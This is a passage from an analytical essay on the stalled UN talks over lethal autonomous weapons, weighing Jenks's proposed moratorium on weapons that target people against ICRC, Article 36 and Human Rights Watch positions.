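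That left the decision to the treaty's review conference in November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Seven states, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pressed for a treaty within one year. After an all-night session, the conference settled on a weaker mandate just before 5 am on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying *The Guardian*, says the mandate gives countries two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said the effort had "run aground". That seems a little harsh, since states have for the first time promised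 to develop rules, though without agreeing to be bound by them.

### Why the talks went so slowly

Solovyeva and Hynek give the best case for Jenks's view that the campaign's methods held the talks back. They say the campaign and its allies made the weapons seem a more urgent threat than an expert debate would have, and that this backfired in two ways. First, so many organisations, journalists and governments took up the cause that they contradicted one another. Human Rights Watch's definition covered weapons that fire at any target, while Amnesty International's covered only weapons that fire at humans. The Dutch group PAX said killer robots did not yet exist, but another group said they were "already here". Second, supporters linked the cause to other fears, such as runaway AI, racial bias in algorithms and weapons of mass destruction, which made the threat harder to define.

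Opponents made use of this. In 2018 China asked for a clear definition before anything else. In 2020 Christopher Ford, then a senior US State Department official, complained in New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* that activists' "Skynet" imagery tended to "short-circuit debate". (Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.)

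But Solovyeva and Hynek collected statements that illustrate their thesis. Such statements can show that the campaign gave its opponents good retorts, but not that the opponents would have agreed to anything without those retorts. Solovyeva and Hynek also support Jenks only in part. Their own definition requires a weapon to select a human target and excludes Patriot, so it wouldn't place the Rubicon in 1980.

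Their main comparison is also weak. They observe that stigma worked against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, each of which got a treaty in much less than a decade. But willing states negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside the CCW, where no reluctant power could stop them, whereas all 128 parties must agree in the CCW. According to *The Guardian*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the CCW hasn't produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years, and the campaign didn't exist for roughly the first 17 of those.

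The consensus rule can't be the whole explanation, because the CCW banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995. The rule matters when some party wants the weapon badly enough to use its veto. Blinding lasers also had a single, easily described effect, which supports Solovyeva and Hynek's argument. The major powers see real advantages in autonomous weapons. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that autonomous functions could let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". China endorsed a ban that same year on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. A government with these interests would probably resist a binding treaty however soberly campaigners talked. After the 2025 declaration by 42 states, Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* called it "bordering on likely" that Russia, the United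 States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument, which is close to what happened.

The alarm may even have helped the talks. It drew unusually many governments to Geneva, and the talks might not have happened without it.

Jenks gave a better explanation for the stalled talks when he told Inverse that they allowed for "willful confusion" by states that would rather be seen to be reaching an agreement than reach one. If states are confused on purpose, the campaign gave them at most an excuse. Russia's conduct fits this explanation well. In 2016 it said talks would be useful only once everyone clearly understood the subject, and in 2017 it said the main problem was that no working samples of the weapons existed. Jenks thought a more focused definition might make a ban more appealing, or at least make it hard for a state to refuse without revealing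 its intentions. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a definition, and eleven weeks later Russia still objected to negotiating a binding treaty.

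## The proposal to restrict weapons that target people

In his abstract, Jenks proposes a "moratorium on LAWS designed primarily to lethally target personnel". It would cover only those lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS) designed mainly to kill people.

Governments could lift the moratorium if machines became good enough, or make it permanent if they didn't. Heyns wanted his to last until the world agreed on a framework. Jenks's sentence sets no end point and doesn't list the activities that would stop, so it leaves open whether a state could keep developing such weapons without deploying them. But a moratorium has the practical advantage that a government can start one alone. The ICRC (2021) said national moratoria on developing or buying autonomous weapons could complement a treaty.

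Jenks described the proposal differently in his Oxford talk. According to the Oxford Law Faculty, he suggested narrowing the campaign's ban to weapons "whose primary use is to target personnel". That version is a ban, and it depends on how armies use a weapon rather than what its makers designed it for. Deaths result from how a weapon is used, but a government can't be sure how soldiers will use it until they do, whereas it can ask about the design before buying the weapon.

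The other words narrow the rule further. "Primarily" exempts a weapon with several purposes if killing people isn't the main one. "Lethally" exempts weapons meant to injure or stun, so the moratorium wouldn't cover a machine that fired rubber bullets into a crowd. "Personnel" is a military word, but Jenks presumably means people in general, since it would be strange to suspend weapons that target soldiers and allow ones that target civilians.

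### Sorting weapons by their targets

Jenks's rule avoids the campaign's difficulty with Phalanx and Patriot because it classifies weapons by what they fire at. Missile defences fire at missiles and aircraft, so militaries could accept the moratorium without giving these systems up.

Jenks may have chosen this line because, according to the Oxford summary, armies have used their anti-materiel weapons for three decades "largely without controversy". That is a reason to expect governments to accept the rule, but it doesn't show that letting a machine choose human targets is wrong. Without some such argument, a moratorium has little point.

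The ICRC has proposed a similar restriction as part of a larger set of rules. It would ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", along with any whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use for the rest, keep them away from civilians, and require a human who can step in and switch them off. The targets would have to be "military objectives by nature", a legal term for things that are military regardless of how they are used, such as missiles, radars, tanks, fighter jets and warships.

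The table applies three rules to five hard cases, on the assumption that each weapon is predictable and in a mode where no human approves individual shots.

| Weapon | A ban on every weapon that selects and engages targets | Jenks's moratorium | The ICRC's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's anti-missile gun | Banned | Allowed | Allowed within limits |
| An air defence that hits a crewed aircraft | Banned | Allowed, because its makers designed it to hit aircraft and missiles | Allowed within limits if the target is a military aircraft |
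| A loitering munition that attacks a crewed tank | Banned | Allowed, although the crew will probably die | Allowed within limits |
| A border sentry gun | Banned | Suspended, if its makers meant it to kill | Banned |
| A drone able to strike vehicles or people | Banned | Depends on which target is its main purpose | Banned if designed for or used against people, otherwise allowed within limits |

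Jenks and the ICRC would prohibit much the same things in the first four cases, but they differ on the drone. Suppose a company designs it to hunt artillery and trucks, and adds software that can also recognise a soldier. An army buys these drones as anti-vehicle weapons and then sends them after infantry. The ICRC's ban would apply once the army used the drone that way, but Jenks's moratorium wouldn't, because the drone still isn't primarily for killing people.

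The word "primarily" in Jenks's proposal leaves room for states to argue that a weapon is exempt because its main purpose is something other than targeting people. In 1996 the parties to the CCW defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The treaty that banned such mines a year later dropped "primarily" so that a state couldn't keep a mine by pointing to a second purpose. Its drafters then had to exempt anti-vehicle mines that also explode when somebody tampers with them. The CCW's rules on incendiary weapons still use the phrase, and the ICRC quotes them as covering weapons "primarily designed to set fire to objects or cause burn injury to persons". Armies have been able to argue that white phosphorus shells are outside those rules because their main purpose is to make smoke.

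It is also harder to pin down what a drone is for than what a mine is for. An anti-vehicle mine typically needs something like the weight of a vehicle to set it off, so its purpose is built into the hardware. Many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets by themselves. According to the ICRC, it would take only "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine" for them to fire by themselves too. It gives the example of remote-controlled sentry guns at certain borders and bases, which pick out human targets but, as far as it knew in 2021, fired only when a person authorised it. Companies had already offered versions that didn't need the person. (Toby Walsh's account of the South Korean sentry robot, which credits it with an automatic mode, isn't necessarily in conflict with this, since an army may own a mode it doesn't use.)

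States already have to repeat their legal review of a weapon when a modification changes how it functions, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains. But the state that made the change carries out the review, and other governments can't see the software. Adding "or used" to Jenks's rule would help more, because it would at least make clear to commanders that sending the drones after infantry was forbidden, though it wouldn't make cheating easier to detect.

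The ICRC (2026) has since proposed a better test in a working paper for the Geneva expert group. It would ban weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that makes the weapon fire, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signature. The ICRC borrowed the language of the mine treaties and replaced a question about the maker's main purpose with a technical one about what sets the weapon off.

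### Why the line should fall at people

Enemy soldiers are lawful targets. If a soldier may shoot them, it isn't obvious why a machine may not. The duty to distinguish combatants from civilians doesn't by itself rule this out, because in some parts of a battlefield everyone is a combatant.

The ICRC answers on legal grounds that a person's status can change within seconds. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to defend themselves. There is no agreed way to surrender; Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to raise it to fire. A tank, by contrast, remains a military object from the time someone switches on the weapon until the weapon strikes.

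The user of an autonomous weapon must judge the lawfulness of every strike in advance, without knowing whom the weapon will hit or when. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such a weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none.

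This is a strong argument about today's target profiles, but it depends on what machines can recognise. In 2013 Jenks thought machines might one day tell combatants from civilians better than soldiers can. The ICRC replies that such hopes rest on the wrong comparison. Humans use both autonomous weapons and other weapons, so it compares humans attacking targets they have chosen with humans releasing a weapon at targets they haven't chosen. That comparison is the right one, but the ICRC's conclusion that autonomous weapons must make compliance harder seems too quick. Better sensors might outweigh the loss of knowledge about the target, and only evidence could show whether they do.

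The ethical argument doesn't depend on how accurate the weapons are. The ICRC uses the term "death by algorithm" for killings decided by a machine. It says most people agree that an algorithm shouldn't determine who lives or dies, because a machine has no moral agency and can't take responsibility. A human can also spare someone the law would allow them to kill.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, disputes arguments of this kind. He observes that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons assumes that they are unacceptable because they aren't human. He challenges both the claim that a decision to kill requires a combatant who can suffer for it and risk his own life, and the claim that machines will never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. If he is right, the case for restricting weapons that target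 people has to rest on how the weapons perform, and a moratorium suits that case better than a permanent ban.

Weapons that target objects can also kill the people inside them, as the Tornado's crew were killed when the Patriot's computer classified their aircraft as a missile. This is a problem for the ethical argument, because an algorithm that selects a crewed tank determines who dies almost as surely as one that selects an infantryman. The ICRC partly concedes this when it contrasts weapons that target people with weapons that target "unmanned military objects such as missiles", which leaves out tanks. The legal argument is stronger here, because a tank is easier to classify than a person and its classification doesn't change. Defenders of the distinction between people and objects should probably rely on the legal argument and accept that it leaves some machine-selected deaths to other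 rules.

### Article 36's case for a ban and for more than a ban

The fullest discussion of this line comes from Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons. In its November 2019 policy note *Targeting people*, Maya Brehm argues that autonomous weapons should be prohibited from targeting people, but that this prohibition wouldn't be enough.

Brehm begins with the danger of hitting the wrong people. She draws a comparison with "signature strikes", in which American drones attacked groups of men who showed characteristics associated with terrorism but whose identities were unknown. Humans took part in every strike, yet critics objected that the characteristics didn't match the legal definition of a target. A machine would have the same problem, because detecting a gun doesn't establish that the person holding it is a fighter, even if the machine also considers his clothes, gestures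 and location. Profiles based on age and sex would put civilian men at particular risk.

Supporters of the weapons might offer to fence off an area and clear everyone out of it first. Brehm replies that anyone found inside would then have to show that he wasn't a target, whereas the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. She also doesn't want today's policy to depend on better software that may never arrive, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". This is a fair objection to deploying the weapons now, but a weaker one to Jenks's moratorium, which would let governments wait and see whether the software works.

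Her deeper objections are to how the machine kills, even when it kills the right person. An attacker should have reasons for killing a particular person at a particular moment, and be able to give them afterwards. A commander who encodes the decision in advance gives up the discretion to hold fire. If nobody can explain why the algorithm picked one person over another, it is hard to hold anyone responsible or to rule out bias. A person whom the weapon treats as sensor data also doesn't get the recognition that human beings owe each other.

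Some of this reasoning would also condemn ordinary artillery fire. An officer who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it either, and few people think shelling a trench is wrong for that reason. The best answer is that the officer has at least chosen that trench at that moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or the moment of attack.

Article 36 cites as legal precedents the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, the stricter rules for anti-personnel mines than for other mines, and the customary rule against using incendiary weapons on people. The ICRC adds the cluster munitions treaty, which exempts certain weapons if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages "a single target object". The ICRC also points out that such bans haven't stopped armies from developing similar technology for use against objects,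 which should reassure the governments Jenks hopes to win over.

Anti-personnel landmines are a much closer precedent than exploding bullets or blinding lasers. States banned the mines largely because they explode no matter who steps on them, and like autonomous weapons, they do so without anyone choosing the victim. States banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers because of the injuries they cause, but a bullet from an autonomous weapon causes the same injury as a bullet from a soldier.

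Article 36 nevertheless thinks a ban on targeting people is not enough. Many of its objections also apply to weapons that attack objects, though it accepts that such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances. It doesn't want a rule to depend on lethality, because weapons aimed at objects can also kill people, and those aimed at people may maim rather than kill. Above all, it fears that governments will accept a ban on anti-personnel weapons in order to leave everything else unregulated.

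### Others who have drawn a similar line

Article 36 had in mind a position paper that, by its account, the German army published in October 2019, raising special concerns about autonomous weapons intended primarily for use against persons. The army excluded weapons intended primarily for use against objects such as projectiles, aircraft, tanks and ships. It also excluded weapons with several purposes and those that apply "non-" or "less-lethal" force, and suggested that banning the rest would be enough. The wording is strikingly close to Jenks's, including "primarily" and "lethal", although nothing indicates that the army got it from him.

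The Pentagon had treated human targets separately even earlier. Its 2012 directive let the armed forces use human-supervised autonomous weapons without special approval to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, unless the weapons would select humans as targets. This exemption fits Patriot and Phalanx, which Anderson and Waxman gave as examples of weapons that already met the directive's definition. The 2023 revision kept the distinction by limiting the exemption to "materiel" targets. Under both versions, the Pentagon can still have autonomous weapons that select people if its own senior officials approve them.

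The campaign has changed its position the most. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes the treaty that the campaign, now a coalition of 270 organisations, wants. The treaty would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data, but it would ban only those that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. It would regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch now mentions Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as existing systems with some autonomy, and notes that militaries have limited these systems' targets and areas of operation.

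This proposal largely answers Jenks's complaint that the campaign couldn't say which existing weapons it would ban. The treaty would cover missile defences but needn't prohibit them, and the ban on targeting people gives governments a fairly clear test. The ban on weapons without meaningful human control is still vague. Human Rights Watch lists factors that might count towards such control, including whether operators understand the system and can intervene, and how long and how widely it operates, but governments can't tell from this list whether their own air defences pass. The campaign's treaty is also broader than Jenks's moratorium because it would apply to police forces as well as armies.

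This is a big change from 2017, when Mary Wareham warned Inverse that partial bans can turn into "rabbit holes" from which negotiators never emerge. According to Inverse, Jenks agreed, which is puzzling because he was proposing a partial ban. He may have meant only that such negotiations drag on. Wareham's worry was reasonable, and Article 36 has a similar fear about the German paper. But the ban on anti-personnel mines was a partial ban, and the demand for a comprehensive ban on killer robots has produced no treaty either.

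### Attacks on people, and the Geneva draft

The best-known report of an autonomous weapon attacking people is the UN panel's account of Libya. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest post on the ICRC's blog, Owuamanam (2026) describes a loitering munition attacking retreating fighters there in 2020 and concludes that "the threshold has already been stepped over once". The manufacturer's denial makes that conclusion less certain.

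The ICRC has been more cautious. In May 2021, two months after UN investigators published their report on Libya, the ICRC wrote that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines. When it reissued its longer paper in 2026, it still described current practice as using autonomous weapons against objects rather than persons, although it cited the UN report as part of a trend towards offensive weapons and new kinds of target.

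The answer also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that lock on to a target a person has already chosen, such as a drone that a pilot aims and software steers for the last few hundred metres. It also leaves out software that recommends targets to an officer, who then decides. Armies can use both to kill many people without breaking any of the rules in the table.

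If the ICRC is right about present practice, Jenks's moratorium would be largely pre-emptive, as the campaign's original ban was meant to be. The ICRC considers this an advantage and thinks a ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed the weapons. A pre-emptive moratorium slightly weakens the charge in Jenks's title, because, like the campaign's ban, it asks governments to stop at a line that most of them haven't crossed.

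The Geneva negotiators have not adopted the proposal. The expert group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target". In August 2026 the ICRC asked the group to add a ban on weapons that target people to its draft report, and to restore from earlier versions a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Human Rights Watch thought that the group weakened the report further before adopting it in September, so the ban is unlikely to have been added. On 18 November, shortly before the review conference was to decide on the next steps, the ICRC called on states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. The conference gave negotiators two more years, in which they could still add a rule on targeting people, but only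 if none of the 128 parties objects.
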